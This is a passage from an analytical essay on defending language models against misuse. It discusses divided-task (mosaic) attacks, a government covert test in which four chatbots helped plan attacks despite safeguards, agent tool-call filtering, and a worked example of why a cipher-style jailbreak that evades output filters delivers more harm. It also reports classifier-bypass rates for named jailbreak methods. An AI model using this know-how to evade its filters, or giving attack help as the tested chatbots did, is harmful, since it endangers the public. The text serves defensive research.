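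A guarantee against combined answers would have to limit how much forbidden information a user can collect in total. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines such a limit and shows that enforcing it makes the model less useful. A less ambitious approach is to judge each query together with the same user's earlier ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) finds that this consistently works better than judging each query alone, and that divided tasks are much harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks. In Llama 3 8B, activations for jailbreak prompts lie near those for requests the model refuses, while activations for most of the divided questions lie near those for harmless ones. An attacker could presumably weaken a defense based on one user's history by using several accounts.

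In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), safeguards were triggered on all four platforms, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They then assembled attack plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience, and judged the plans largely viable.

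The test provides little evidence about output filters. GAO withheld its methods and ran too few trials for statistical analysis. The scenarios involved an explosive device and the electrical grid, while Anthropic's published classifiers cover other weapons, so a filter of that kind may not have been designed to flag the responses. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over ordinary web searches, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful.

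### Actions before any final text

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on a chatbot with preset questions. An agent, by contrast, is a model that uses tools, for example to run code or send email. Its actions can take effect long before it writes a final message, so a filter that checks only that message would run too late to block them.

Having the filter check every tool call before it runs restores the guarantee only for calls that are recognizably harmful by themselves. A harmful task can also consist of harmless calls. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) builds a test from 101 hand-written tasks in which no single step is harmful but completing all the steps achieves a harmful goal. Agents may also make mosaic attacks easier. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a tool can itself combine permitted outputs into something harmful, so the user may not need to know how the parts fit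 together.

Timing matters more for actions than for text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks with the same structure. It marks the request at which each harmful goal becomes achievable. If that is the fifth request, a filter that first flags the task at the sixth has classified it correctly but hasn't prevented anything. A harder version also inserts harmless requests between the harmful ones.

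### Multiplying the layers

Most developers use an output filter in addition to refusal training. For a given family of jailbreaks, let c be the probability that the model complies and m the probability that the filter misses the resulting answer. A harmful answer then reaches the user with probability c × m. Here are two invented families:

| Family | Model complies (c) | Filter misses (m) | Harm delivered (c × m) |
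|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Family A would look more dangerous in a test of the model alone, but family B delivers about 27 times as much harm with the filter in place. A could be a role-play that produces plain English, and B could be a cipher that often confuses the model but also hides the answer from the filter.

The average success rate over the two families is about 0.12, but an attacker who knows the system will choose B and succeed 24% of the time. Five independent attempts with B would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. It is also wrong to multiply the average compliance rate by the average miss rate (0.65 × 0.305, or about 0.20), because the miss rate has to be measured on the answers that each family produces.

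A model that writes in cipher makes more mistakes, which used to make disguised answers less useful to attackers, but this protection is weakening. Zhu and colleagues used harmless biology questions to measure how much accuracy Claude models lose under the 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1%, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Agents may still lose more, since a preliminary test on one agentic task found a loss of 40%.

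Boundary Point Jailbreaking barely has this drawback, with a loss of less than 5% on the three models that the classifier protects. Zhu and colleagues measured 92% to 100% for it, which is an estimate of m. Because m is so close to 1, the harm delivered is nearly equal to c, and the remaining protection against this attack comes almost entirely from the model's own refusal.
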